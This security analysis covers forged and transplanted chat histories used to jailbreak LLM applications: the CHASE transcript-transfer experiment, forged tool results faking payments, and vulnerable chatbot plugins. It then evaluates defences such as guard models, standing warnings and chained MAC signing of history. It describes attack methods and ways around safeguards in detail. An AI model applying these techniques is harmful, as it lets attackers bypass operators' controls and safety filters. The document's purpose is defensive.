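Anthropic has since gone further by adding a check for edited histories. Its newer models return their reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the caller sends back with the next request. If anything before a block has changed, the API rejects the request or, if the developer prefers, removes the block. The check has covered every account on Claude Fable 5.2 since that model's release on 9 November 2026. On several slightly older models, it covers only accounts created since the end of August. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the check is mainly meant to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models. The check protects the thinking blocks, but it protects visible messages only if a block follows them. Anthropic's documentation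 makes clear that a conversation with no thinking blocks cannot fail the check, so the check would not catch a wholly invented one. Either of Microsoft's proposed remedies, signing the chat history or keeping it on the server, would protect the visible messages too.

### Who "the client" is

Microsoft blames the attack on "client-supplied" history, but a typical LLM application has two clients. The customer's browser is a client of the operator's server, which is in turn a client of the model provider. The same request means different things at each boundary.

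When an operator sends a conversation to a model provider, the operator is acting as a developer and is entitled to write the chat history. Developers insert sample exchanges to show a model the style they want, shorten old conversations to save money, and move conversations from one model to another. Anthropic restricts the editing of earlier messages but acknowledges that it has legitimate uses. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has even more freedom, because there is no operator to deceive.

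The person sending requests from a browser to the operator's server is a member of the public, and the operator meant to let them write only as a user. If the server accepts whatever history the browser sends, that person can also write as the assistant, and sometimes as the operator. Microsoft says ChatGPT and Copilot aren't susceptible because they keep the conversation on their own servers. GPT-4.5 nevertheless completed nine tasks when the researchers supplied the history themselves, so ChatGPT's protection against this attack comes from the application around the model.

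Many small websites don't have that protection. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website. Eight of them, installed on about 8,000 sites, sent the chat history from the visitor's browser with every message and never verified it. Seven of the eight also accepted forged system messages, which models treat as instructions from the operator. Forged histories made it three to eight times easier to get a chatbot to do things outside its job, such as writing code on a shop's account. Operators would have had trouble noticing because the plugins' dashboards didn't show the forged messages.

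The figure of 8,000 sites somewhat overstates the exposure. When Kaya and colleagues visited 200 of the sites in their wider sample, only 125 had a working chatbot. The maker of the most widely used plugin, which accounted for about half of the 8,000, fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

Larger companies have made the same mistake. In December 2025 the security firm Pen Test Partners reported flaws in the customer-service chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. According to CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, the chatbot's interface sent the entire conversation to the server at each turn, and some messages carried a signature showing that they had passed a content check. But the server properly validated only the latest message, as City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports, so a visitor could change the earlier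 ones and avoid the filter. City AM says that Eurostar has fixed the flaws, but the tester wrote in a blog post that he didn't know whether the company had fixed all of them.

### Whether this counts as a vulnerability

Russinovich and Salem call the reliance on client-supplied history a critical vulnerability, but there is a respectable case against that description. Providers document the ability to write history as a feature, so a developer who uses it has not broken into anything. And if a public help chatbot has no tools and no private data, a visitor who gets past its filter only sees unusual text on their own screen, without involving anyone else's account, money or information. Eurostar's chatbot was close to this because it had no connection to sensitive customer data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure*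 (2025). The testers warned, however, that the same flaws would matter more if Eurostar later added bookings or account access.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the two boundaries are treated separately. A developer may write any history, but the provider's ban on ricin recipes still applies. If the model supplies the recipe, that is a safety failure in its training or the provider's filters. Letting a browser write assistant messages on an operator's server is an ordinary access control failure, and it exists even if the model behaves perfectly. It seems right to always call this access control failure a vulnerability and to rate its severity by what the application can do, so the severity is low for a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours.

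### A payment that never happened

The attack becomes much more serious when an application can spend money. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026), a July article from the internet security company Akamai, uses the example of Varda, a fictional travel agent built on an LLM. Varda can search for flights, take payments, make and cancel bookings, and send emails. Its system prompt forbids it from confirming a booking without a successful payment on record.

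Varda checks the chat history for that record. In a normal booking, the payment program returns a tool result with a transaction number, and the software adds that result to the history. The model then passes the number to the booking program. If a customer can insert a false tool result, the model finds a successful payment in the history and can request the ticket without breaking its instructions. Stricter instructions would not help much, because the model would still be relying on false evidence.

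Amit concludes that the model should never be the final authority on whether a step has happened. Each program behind the agent should check its own inputs, for instance by confirming that a transaction number exists in the payment database. The check belongs there because the payment system made the record when the money moved, and customers can't write to it through the chat. The model, by contrast, receives all its information about the payment as text, which the customer controls in this attack.

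Confirming that the number exists would stop an invented payment, but it would not stop a recorded one. Suppose a customer paid $60 for a short flight last month, and the number from that payment now appears in the history of a $600 booking. The number is genuine and the database contains it. Before issuing a ticket, the booking program therefore has to establish several further facts:

- the payment succeeded, and nobody has refunded it since
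- it came from this customer, for this flight and for the full price
- no earlier booking has used it

The program should also mark the payment as used in the same database operation that creates the booking. Otherwise two requests sent at the same moment could both pass the check and use the same payment. Ann's payment order needed the same protections, binding and single use, but here they apply to a claim that somebody has paid.

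Varda is fictional, so the example doesn't show how often a real agent would accept a false payment record. The back-end check is worth having whatever that rate is. It adds about one database lookup per booking and also catches accidental errors, such as a transaction number the model copied incorrectly. Operators who keep the history on their own servers need the check too, because a customer may still get the model to accept a false claim of payment through ordinary messages. Kaya and colleagues found that carefully hardened system prompts could keep a chatbot from doing unrelated tasks but gave limited protection against attacks that misused its tools.

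The method requires a trustworthy record. If a customer claims that the assistant promised a refund yesterday, the operator can verify this only if it kept its own copy of the conversation. For most of Microsoft's 11 tasks, there is nothing to look up because the harm is in the text itself. Microsoft recommends filters on the model's input and output for such cases. One advantage of an output filter against invented history is that it can evaluate the answer regardless of who wrote the messages that led to it.

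## Jailbroken conversations recorded on one model and sent to another: the CHASE experiment

Microsoft's researchers wrote the assistant's side of the conversation themselves. An attacker can also jailbreak a weak model, save the transcript and send it to a stronger model as if it were that model's own earlier conversation. The stronger model can't detect the swap because it keeps no memory of its own, as *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) explains. *CHASE*, a paper by Hao, Li and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, tested this attack on seven models and provides the clearest measurement so far of how much a recorded conversation helps an attacker.

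### Recording and transfer

To find a model that was easy to jailbreak, the researchers compared eight and chose Qwen1.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it produced harmful answers most often. For each harmful request, they held six conversations with it, each with four messages from the attacker and four replies. The attacker's messages did not depend on the replies, so software could send them automatically. The researchers then kept the transcripts that GPT-4 rated as harmful.

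To attack a target model, the researchers gave it one of these transcripts as its chat history, changing only the format, and added a new user message. This message was always the same and did not name the harmful subject. If the target refused, they started again with another transcript for the same request, making up to six attempts per request.

The requests came from two public collections, 520 from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4 rated it at least 3 on a five-point harm scale, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark flagged it, and at least three of five security specialists called it harmful. This is stricter than the usual practice of relying on a single model to judge answers.

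| Target | AdvBench, bare request | AdvBench, with recording | JailbreakBench, bare request | JailbreakBench, with recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.8% | 98.3% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0% | 89% |
| ChatGLM-4 | 1.3% | 92.7% | 2% | 89% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.8% | 85.8% | 0% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% | 94.6% | 1% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0% | 78% |

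Hao and colleagues conclude that models with better reasoning resist better, but in their own table the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, resisted best.

Other attacks also worked on these models, so the comparison with bare requests overstates the recordings' power. DRA, which hides a harmful request inside a single message, succeeded 85.6% of the time on GPT-4o. On Llama 3 70B, its success rate was 85.2%, practically the same as that of the recordings.

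The paper also doesn't compare recordings with invented histories, so it can't establish that real model output works better than text the attacker made up. Meng and colleagues, also using AdvBench, had success rates of 82% on GPT-4o and 89% on Llama 3.1 8B with invented histories and up to ten queries per request. These rates are 13 and 6 points lower than those for recordings, but the two teams judged success differently and allowed different numbers of tries.

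A single recording is also less reliable than the table's 95.2% success rate for GPT-4o on AdvBench suggests. Each success took 2.4 sends on average, and the researchers stopped at the first success, so at most about 42% of sends can have worked. The overall rate was higher because they tried spare recordings when one failed.

### Newer models

The newest of the seven targets date from 2024. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of CHASE on models from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on current models comes from similar experiments.

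The closest experiment is in *ContextualJailbreak*, which used software to evolve simulated conversations against gpt-oss-120b, then sent the 40 most harmful ones, word for word, to five commercial models. It counted answers that gave nearly complete harmful instructions or worse.

| Target | Nearly complete or worse | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 17.5% |
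| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 5% |

Supplying a ready-made history therefore still worked on some models released after CHASE's targets, but much less well on others. The figures are less reliable than Hao's because one model graded the answers and no human checked them. The assistant messages were also invented, although another model wrote them.

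The same study gives a reason to expect CHASE to do worse today. Conversations evolved against weaker open-weight models rarely worked on gpt-oss-120b, with success rates of 2%, 6% and 24% depending on the source model. Conversations evolved against gpt-oss-120b worked 46% to 72% of the time on the weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their competition. CHASE sends conversations from a weak model to a stronger one, and its success rates may be high because even the stronger models of 2024 were still easy to jailbreak. It isn't certain that CHASE would do worse, because the software in *ContextualJailbreak* stopped searching once a conversation had fully succeeded, so against a weak model it could stop at a fairly crude one.

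How much an earlier conversation matters also varies by model. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) sent 1,000 requests about illegal activities to each of seven models, once at the end of a live conversation and once alone. The conversation raised the attack success rate from 28.9% to 43.9% against GPT-5 and from 27.4% to 59.4% against GPT-4o. The rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed close to zero either way. But the same model was the most vulnerable in Do's test of fabricated openings, so a model that resists a live conversation may still be vulnerable to fabricated messages attributed to it.

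Some recorded attacks have almost stopped working on the newest models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed attacks that disguise the wording of a request succeeded in 0.17% of roughly 50,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. The study did not test conversation histories transplanted from one model to another. It warns against assuming that each release is safer than the last, because a one-message persuasion attack succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1.

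### The cost per target

Preparing a recording took an average of 8.5 queries and about 10,000 tokens on AdvBench. Using it took another two to three queries per target. Since the recording can go to any number of targets, the preparation cost per target shrinks as the attacker adds more. With GPT-4o's figure of 2.4 sends, the average number of queries per target for *n* targets is

$$c(n) = \frac{8.5}{n} + 2.4$$

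The 8.5 figure is somewhat low because Hao and colleagues left out recordings that they made but never used. Recording six conversations with four replies each takes 24 queries to Qwen, not counting the queries that write the attacker's messages and score the results. For an attacker who wants all six recordings ready in advance, the figure is therefore at least 24.

| Number of targets | Queries per target, 8.5 to prepare | Queries per target, 24 to prepare |
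|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 26.4 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

By the twentieth target, it hardly matters which preparation figure is right, assuming every new target is about as easy as GPT-4o was. If a model refuses all six recordings, the attacker has used six queries without success.

The researchers compare their 8.5 queries with the 286 that the competing method LLM-Fuzzer needed to find a working jailbreak template. That comparison holds for someone with one harmful request. But a template normally has a slot that can hold many different requests, while each CHASE recording is tied to one. Recordings for all 520 AdvBench requests would take about 4,400 queries at 8.5 each, so someone with a long list of requests could need far fewer queries with one good template.

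For an operator, where the queries go matters more than how many there are. The attacker does the trial and error on the weak model, which they can run on their own hardware, and sends the operator only the last two or three requests. A limit on requests per minute will not stop so few. Hao and colleagues report no trouble with rate limits while transferring their recordings.

### Which recordings transfer

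A transcript from a successful jailbreak does not always work on another model. Hao and colleagues jailbroke Qwen with two other attacks in place of their own and transferred the transcripts in the same way. On GPT-4o, the AdvBench success rate fell from 95.2% with their own attack to 60.8% with CFA, a multi-message attack, and 21.9% with DRA. The pattern was similar on the other six targets.

After examining the outputs, the researchers concluded that the DRA and CFA transcripts were obviously harmful and that the target models rejected them. This complicates their explanation that the attack works because models tend to keep a conversation consistent. If consistency were enough, an openly harmful history should have worked at least as well.

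DRA succeeded 85.6% of the time when sent directly to GPT-4o as a fresh message. Recording the attack on Qwen and sending the transcript to GPT-4o cut that rate by about three quarters. The experiment doesn't isolate the reason, but DRA's transcripts are shorter because the attack uses a single message, and the researchers had presumably written their closing message to suit their own transcripts. The 95% figure comes from recordings made for this purpose, so a jailbroken chat that a stranger has posted online may do much worse.

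This limits how much filters can help, because models already tend to refuse the histories that are easiest to recognise as harmful. Gradual conversations were also better at jailbreaking Qwen in the first place. The attacker's side of the conversation worked for 72.1% of the AdvBench requests when it was packed into one message, and for all of them when it was spread over four.

Hao and colleagues also checked whether the targets were just repeating the harmful text in their history. On AdvBench, GPT-4 rated the new answers 0.12 to 0.29 points more harmful than the recordings on the five-point scale. The cosine similarity between recording and answer never exceeded 0.64 on AdvBench or 0.70 on JailbreakBench, so the answers were not copies. They could still have reused parts of the recordings, since a similarity score for whole texts is a poor measure of overlap between individual passages.

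The attack's value is questionable because the attacker already has Qwen's harmful answer before contacting the target, and an increase of a fifth of a point is a small gain for the extra work. A stronger model might give more accurate instructions, but the harm score doesn't measure accuracy. An attacker would have a clearer motive for targeting an agent, since they may want it to use its tools, but CHASE tested only text answers.

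### A guard model and a standing warning

One of the three defences Hao and colleagues tried was a guard model, a separate model that classifies messages as safe or harmful. They used Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B to check each user message with the recorded history as context. If the guard classified the message as harmful, the software replaced it with a notice telling the target to refuse.

Another defense was a standing warning, an instruction to refuse harmful requests even if they come indirectly or through the conversation history. The software placed it in front of every user message. The researchers also tried the warning in the system prompt, but only on the three Llama models, where attacks still succeeded 2.3% to 9.6% of the time on AdvBench. Operators can generally set a system prompt for closed models too.

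The researchers measured the side effects of each defence with two further tests. AlpacaEval has 805 ordinary instructions, and its win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o prefers to a reference answer. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, and its score is the share of prompts that the model handles correctly, answering the harmless ones and refusing the harmful ones. The results for GPT-4o were as follows.

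| Defence | AdvBench attacks that succeeded | JailbreakBench attacks that succeeded | AlpacaEval win rate | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 89% | 51.3% | 98.2% |
| Guard model | 78.1% | 71% | 45.0% | 82.0% |
| Warning in the user's prompt | 12.3% | 8% | 49.7% | 97.1% |

The 17-point drop understates the guard's effect, because the attacker could try another recording after a refusal. If all six recordings were available for every request and each worked independently at the same rate, the overall success rates of 95.2% without the guard and 78.1% with it would correspond to about 40% and 22% per send. On those assumptions, the guard stopped nearly half of the sends that would have worked. The warning brought the rate per send down to about 2%.

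The guard read only the input, but an operator could also check the target's answers before delivering them. GPT-4 and the HarmBench classifier had both flagged every answer that counted as a success, so using either one for this check would by definition have caught them all. The paper doesn't report how many harmless answers the check would also have blocked, and an attacker who expected it could ask for the answer in disguised form.

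The warning's result needs more caution than the guard's. The warning explicitly mentions the conversation history, so it fits this attack closely, and the attack was not adapted to get around it. An attacker who knew about the warning could change the closing message or make different recordings, and would probably do better than 12.3%. The operator's server also has to add the warning, because if the visitor's browser assembles the request, the visitor can leave it out.

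Kumarappan and Mujoo propose a different defence, which they call pretext stripping. The safety system evaluates the last message again without the conversation before it. That makes sense for their own attacks, where the last message contains the harmful request. It would not help against CHASE, whose last message looks vague on its own and gets its meaning from the earlier messages.

A signature check would reject the transcript without evaluating its content, because the target's service never signed Qwen's replies. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) reports a small test in which a related integrity check caught all ten falsified histories but none of the attacks in the current prompt.

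### Whether operators will accept the cost

Hao and colleagues claim that commercial services rarely use refusal rules or check conversation histories, because even small losses of helpfulness harm the user experience. They give little evidence of what services do. For the claim about histories, they cite a 2023 paper on how question-answering systems represent earlier dialogue, which seems an odd source on commercial practice.

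Their measurements support the claim for the guard they tested. The guard lowered GPT-4o's XSTest score by 16.2 points, or 73 of the 450 prompts. A guard has no obvious way of making the model answer more of the harmful prompts, so most of the 73 were probably harmless prompts that it blocked. If all of them were, it blocked 29% of the harmless set. XSTest's harmless prompts are written to resemble dangerous ones, so the guard would block a smaller share of ordinary users' prompts. But the win rate on AlpacaEval, which consists of everyday instructions, also fell by about an eighth. Few businesses would accept these drops for a guard that still lets the attack succeed 78% of the time.

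The warning lowered scores by only 1.1 points on XSTest, or five prompts out of 450, and 1.6 points on AlpacaEval, or about 13 wins out of 805. A difference that small could be chance for any one model, but all seven models lost a little, so the effect is probably real. (The AlpacaEval table probably contains a copying error, since it gives Llama 3.2 3B exactly the same scores as GPT-4o both without a defence and with the warning.) Adding a sentence to each prompt adds almost nothing to running costs. An operator worried about these attacks seems to have little reason not to use the warning, and the paper presents no evidence that operators have considered and rejected it.

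Anthropic's early experience gives the claim some support, but the company's later work undermines it. An early version of its classifiers, which screen conversations for jailbreaks, had limited use because it refused 0.38% of production traffic (about 1 request in 260) and added 23% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Zhou, Leike and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in which a classifier that needs little computation screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. Unlike the guard in Hao's test, the replacement evaluates the model's answers together with the conversation that led to them.

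*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the new system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, it requires about 1% more computation. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, red-teamers found no single jailbreak that got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

These figures are Anthropic's own. The company designed the classifiers mainly to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a filter for the much wider range of requests in AdvBench would probably refuse more honest users. The result also concerns universal jailbreaks, which have to work on many questions, so it doesn't give a success rate for recordings that each target one. It does show that a commercial provider will pay to run a check that reads the whole conversation once the check is accurate enough.

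Smaller operators can't build such a system, but they can measure a warning's side effects by rerunning a few thousand ordinary customer conversations with the warning in place and counting how many requests the model newly refuses.

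## Signing the chat history or keeping it on the server

A service can control where a chat history comes from instead of relying on guard models and standing warnings to get the model to refuse a bad one. Russinovich and Salem proposed two ways to do this after their Context Compliance Attack. The service can keep the conversation on its own server, or sign it before sending it to the client and check the signature when it comes back. Either method stops invented conversations and recordings from other models. But a signature doesn't stop users from sending their own genuine conversation twice, and keeping the history on the server prevents this only if the service also limits how users return to old conversations.

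### Sending an identifier instead of a transcript

With server-held history, the shop's server creates a record with a long random identifier when a customer opens a chat. The customer's browser then sends only the identifier and each new message. The server finds the record, checks that it belongs to the logged-in customer, adds the new message with the label "user", and sends the whole conversation to the model. It then stores the model's answer and sends a copy to the browser.

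The server never reads assistant messages from the browser, so the customer can't alter or invent them, or use a transcript recorded on another model as the history. Without the ownership check, anyone who learned another customer's identifier could continue that customer's conversation, and probably read it too.

Customers can still reopen their own conversations. A customer who jailbroke the assistant last month can use the identifier to restore that conversation with every compliant answer in place. Some interfaces also let the caller go back to an earlier point. OpenAI, for example, gives each stored response an identifier, and a new request can branch from any earlier response that is still available. If an operator lets the browser choose the response, a customer could try many different questions from the same jailbroken point.

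Microsoft's proposal is about model providers, but an operator can do the same thing without its provider's help by keeping the history in its own database and sending it to the provider on every turn. This is enough to stop a customer from forging messages in the browser. A provider's storage doesn't protect an operator that uses it improperly. OpenAI's API also accepts user and assistant messages that the caller wrote, so an operator that forwards whatever the browser sends is still exposed.

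### Storage, privacy and portability

Russinovich and Salem warn that keeping every user's chat history could be expensive. The text takes little space. A million conversations, each with 40 messages of 1,000 characters, come to about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Images, documents and long tool results take far more. The operator also needs a database that all its servers can reach quickly, with backups and a way to delete records. Microsoft's blog post on the attack suggests keeping only "limited conversation state", which would reduce the cost.

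Privacy may be a bigger concern. Stored conversations can leak, and a court can order the operator to hand them over. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default and lets developers turn this off, but the limit doesn't apply to messages in a stored conversation. If an organisation has a zero data retention arrangement with OpenAI, its software has to send the history back itself.

Stored history can also be hard to move. In July 2025, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, that the service would not export a model's encrypted reasoning from stored responses. The developer therefore could not keep the reasoning when moving a conversation between projects partway through or resuming it after 30 days. OpenAI may have changed this since. An operator with its own copy of the visible messages can at least move those to another provider.

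### A tag for every turn

Signing lets the client keep the transcript. The simplest tool is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag of, say, 32 bytes that the server computes from the message and a secret key. Changing one character of the message produces a completely different tag, and nobody can compute the new tag without the key. The same service creates and checks the tags, so it never has to share the key.

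AATMF recommends that services "sign or hash" model responses to detect fabricated assistant messages. An ordinary hash would not be enough if the client holds it, because an attacker could invent a message, compute its hash and attach it.

Separate tags on individual messages would also leave gaps. A user could remove a refusal from the middle of a conversation, or combine messages from several conversations, and every remaining tag would still be valid. A chained tag prevents this by including the position of each turn and the tag before it:

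$$\text{tag}_i = \text{MAC}(K;\ \text{account},\ \text{session},\ i,\ \text{expiry}_i,\ H(\text{turn}_i),\ \text{tag}_{i-1})$$

*K* is the server's secret key and *H* is a hash function. A turn is one user message and everything the service added in response, including tool calls, tool results and the model's answer. The account identifies the customer, the session identifies the conversation, and *i* is the turn number. The server refuses the tag after its expiry time. Each tag is computed from the previous one, so the latest tag depends on the entire conversation. The first turn uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous tag. The software must also mark where each field ends, or account 12 in session 3 could produce the same input as account 1 in session 23.

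With every new message, the client sends the transcript, the expiry times and the latest tag. The server takes the account from the customer's login, recomputes the chain from the first turn, and compares the result with the tag it received. If they match and the latest tag has not expired, the server runs the model and issues a tag for the new turn. For an ordinary transcript, the check takes well under a millisecond.

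### Five histories put through the check

Suppose a customer has a six-turn conversation with the shop's assistant and jailbreaks it at turn 4. The customer or someone else then sends the server one of five histories.

If the customer alters a word in the assistant's answer at turn 3, the hash of that turn changes, and so do the third tag and every tag after it. The server's result no longer matches the tag that came with the transcript, so the server refuses the request.

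An invented seventh turn also fails, because the customer would need the key to compute its tag. A CHASE recording fails for the same reason.

A friend might log in to their own account and send the customer's transcript. Every word is authentic and the service issued the tag, but the server uses the friend's account number when it recomputes the chain and gets a different result. The server would have accepted the transcript if the tag had been computed without the account number.

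The customer can also resend their own six turns with the original tag and a different question at the end. The account, session, turns and key haven't changed, so the tag matches and the server accepts the history.

Finally, the customer can rewind by sending only the first four turns, the fourth tag and a new question. The server issued that tag after turn 4, so it doesn't cover turns 5 and 6. The server accepts this history too, and the customer has a second branch that starts from the jailbroken answer.

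| History | Chained tag without expiry | Chained tag with expiry | Chained tag, expiry and a record of the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered turn | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Invented turn | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Another user's transcript | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Own transcript sent again | Accepted | Accepted until it expires | Refused |
| Rewind and new branch | Accepted | Accepted until it expires | Refused |

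A better tag can't fix the problems in the last two rows. If the server has no clock and no memory of earlier requests, its decision depends only on the key and the history it receives. It accepted that history the first time, so it will accept it every time. The same reasoning applies to the rewind, because an honest customer who had just finished turn 4 would send exactly the same four turns and the same tag. A server that has no record of whether turn 5 took place must accept both requests or refuse both.

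An expiry time lets the server reject old histories, but it must leave honest customers enough time to read an answer and reply. If a history expires after an hour, an attacker can resend it as often as they like until then. The attacker can also send a harmless message just before it expires and get a new turn with a new expiry time.

### What the server has to remember

To refuse the last two histories, the server must store the latest tag it issued in each session and accept only requests that end with it. After turn 6, it refuses a request that ends with the fourth tag. Once it has accepted turn 7, it also refuses a request that ends with the sixth tag, so each tag works like a nonce.

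This record might take 100 bytes per session, or 100 megabytes for a million sessions, compared with 40 gigabytes for the transcripts in the earlier example. It contains nothing the customer wrote, so a service can enforce freshness without keeping conversations. Russinovich and Salem call signatures the "more scalable approach", but the record removes part of that advantage because every server that might receive the customer's next message needs the current tag.

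Two requests that end with the same tag can arrive together, so the server should check the tag and mark it as used in a single database operation. If the connection drops after the server marks the sixth tag as used but before its answer reaches the customer, the customer has no seventh tag and can't continue. To prevent this, the server can keep its answer for a few minutes and return it if exactly the same request arrives again. An attacker who resends a refused request then gets the same refusal instead of another chance at an answer.

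For a chatbot that only produces text, keeping a record of past turns to check that a history is fresh has a fairly small benefit. A customer who has jailbroken a conversation can just ask the next question in it. The record stops them from trying 100 different questions from the same point, but they can open a new session and repeat the jailbreak. Refusing altered, invented and borrowed histories is much more useful and doesn't require the record. Freshness matters more when a history contains evidence for an action, such as a payment, but even then a one-use ticket for the tool result protects the action more directly.

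### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check

The three large providers have all deployed something like one of Microsoft's remedies, mostly to preserve a model's hidden reasoning between requests. The table is based on their documentation from mid to late 2026.

| Mechanism | Does it cover visible assistant text? | What the documentation allows in another conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's signed thinking blocks, on models with the history check | Only text that comes before a thinking block | The API rejects or drops a block if the history before it has changed |
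| OpenAI's stored conversations | Yes | The caller can continue a conversation in later sessions and on other devices |
| OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items | No | Not stated |
| Google's thought signatures | No, because the API doesn't enforce signatures on text | A placeholder lets developers bring in tool calls from another model |

These mechanisms originally had the weakness in the third row of the earlier table. In August 2025, Anthropic described the signature on a thinking block only as proof that Claude had generated it. The cryptographer Matthew Green tested both companies' blocks the following May. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, Green (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI rejected any block he had altered but accepted unaltered ones in other sessions, and even in other accounts. In most cases the model showed no sign of having read the replayed block, but in one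 test GPT-5.5 printed a number that came from the reasoning in a different account.

Green concluded that each provider probably protected all its customers' reasoning with a single key, and argued that a block should not work outside its own session and account. OpenAI told him it could not reproduce his findings. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues later found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not tie blocks to a session or account. They report that the providers have since largely fixed this by tying each block to its conversation and model.

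Anthropic's current check is the closest of these to the chained tag. It covers the system prompt and the tools as well as earlier messages. Each thinking block also records the one before it, so removing one from the middle invalidates all the later ones. According to Anthropic, for Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a block works only in the account that created it or in a linked account. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 can read reasoning from some other Claude models but not from any Fable or Mythos model.

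The five histories get different results from this check because it protects a visible message only if a thinking block follows it. An altered or invented turn with no thinking block after it can therefore pass. When a transcript comes from an unlinked account, the API drops the reasoning and continues with the visible text. The documented rules also allow a caller to resend a genuine transcript with a new message at the end, or to rewind to an earlier turn, because the history before each remaining thinking block is unchanged. Anthropic doesn't state a limit on how often a caller can do either.

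Anthropic's check uses the operator's account, through which all of the shop's customers reach Claude, so Anthropic can't tell whether one customer has sent another's transcript. Only the operator knows which customer is logged in, so it has to bind each transcript to a customer itself.

OpenAI provides encrypted reasoning items for callers who manage their own history. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the caller receives the reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back with later requests. The visible assistant messages are ordinary, unprotected input. The documentation doesn't cover what happens when a caller sends an item in a different conversation, so the best evidence that OpenAI now refuses it is the report by Panfilov and colleagues.

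Google's signatures give even less assurance about the history. Google's *Thought signatures* says that the API strictly validates signatures on tool calls only within the current turn. If Gemini makes several calls at once, only the first has a signature. The caller supplies the tool results, which are unsigned. In the travel agent example, a signature could show that Gemini generated the call to take a payment, but the customer could still forge a result showing that the payment succeeded.

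Google discourages developers from inserting tool calls that Gemini did not make, but it documents placeholder values that skip validation for developers who must do so. This exception fits the purpose of the check, since Google's cloud documentation, also titled *Thought signatures*, says that stricter validation improves the model's performance when it uses tools. Operators can't rely on the check as a defence against forged history.

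### Attacks that neither remedy reaches

A user can open a new session and type the same messages that led to a jailbreak last time. The new conversation is genuine, so checking its history does not stop the attack. This attack is less reliable than replaying the whole history, but it does not require the assistant's earlier replies, and people who share jailbreaks usually share the user's messages.

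Attackers can also paste an entire transcript into one user message. The server correctly records that the user wrote it, even though parts of the text look like assistant messages. *ContextualJailbreak* found that such a block still influences models, though less than invented turns do. Keeping the history on the server or signing it would therefore weaken this kind of attack but not stop it.

Both remedies also preserve harmful content. If a user jailbreaks the assistant, the service stores or signs the harmful answer like any other. The tag shows only where the answer came from, so a filter still has to check the whole history.

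Neither remedy helps with a model that attackers run on their own computers. Russinovich and Salem suggest building signature checks into the model, so that it rejects any history without a valid signature. This seems unlikely to stop someone who has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because they could change the software around the model or retrain it to ignore the check. Microsoft acknowledges in its blog post that the attack is difficult to address completely for open models.

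### Honest edits that strict checking breaks

Strict checking of the chat history can block the sample exchanges, shortened conversations and moves between providers that developers rely on. It can also stop users from correcting a typo in an earlier message, asking for a second answer or exploring two versions of a plan.

Anthropic's documentation shows how easily software can break such a rule by accident. Some programs put the current time in the system prompt and update it with every request. Others add a temporary reminder for the model and delete it on the next turn. Even a link to the latest screenshot causes a mismatch, because the image at that address changes. In each case, the thinking blocks that follow the change become invalid.

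To avoid a mismatch, Anthropic lets developers add new instructions at the end of the conversation instead of rewriting the system prompt, and its servers can shorten a long conversation without causing one. Developers can also keep the application running by dropping the invalid thinking blocks, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which developers pay for.

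An operator can avoid much of the conflict by checking only what comes from the customer's browser. After the check, the operator's server can add sample exchanges, summarise old turns or switch providers, because the operator is entitled to make those changes. The server can then sign a summary as a new starting point for the conversation. Changes that customers make themselves still need a compromise.

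| What the customer wants to do | Problem under strict checking | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an earlier message | All later turns become invalid | The server starts a new branch before that message and drops the later turns |
| Compare several branches | Only the latest turn is valid | The server allows a limited number of branches and records where each began |
| Retry after a lost connection | The server has already marked the tag as used | The server returns the answer it saved |
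| Bring a conversation from another assistant | The old messages have no tags from this service | The server adds them as quoted text in a user message |

The limit on branches should apply to the account as well as to each conversation, or a customer could get more attempts by copying the conversation. Asking for a second answer should count towards the limit too, since it gives an attacker another chance with the same input.

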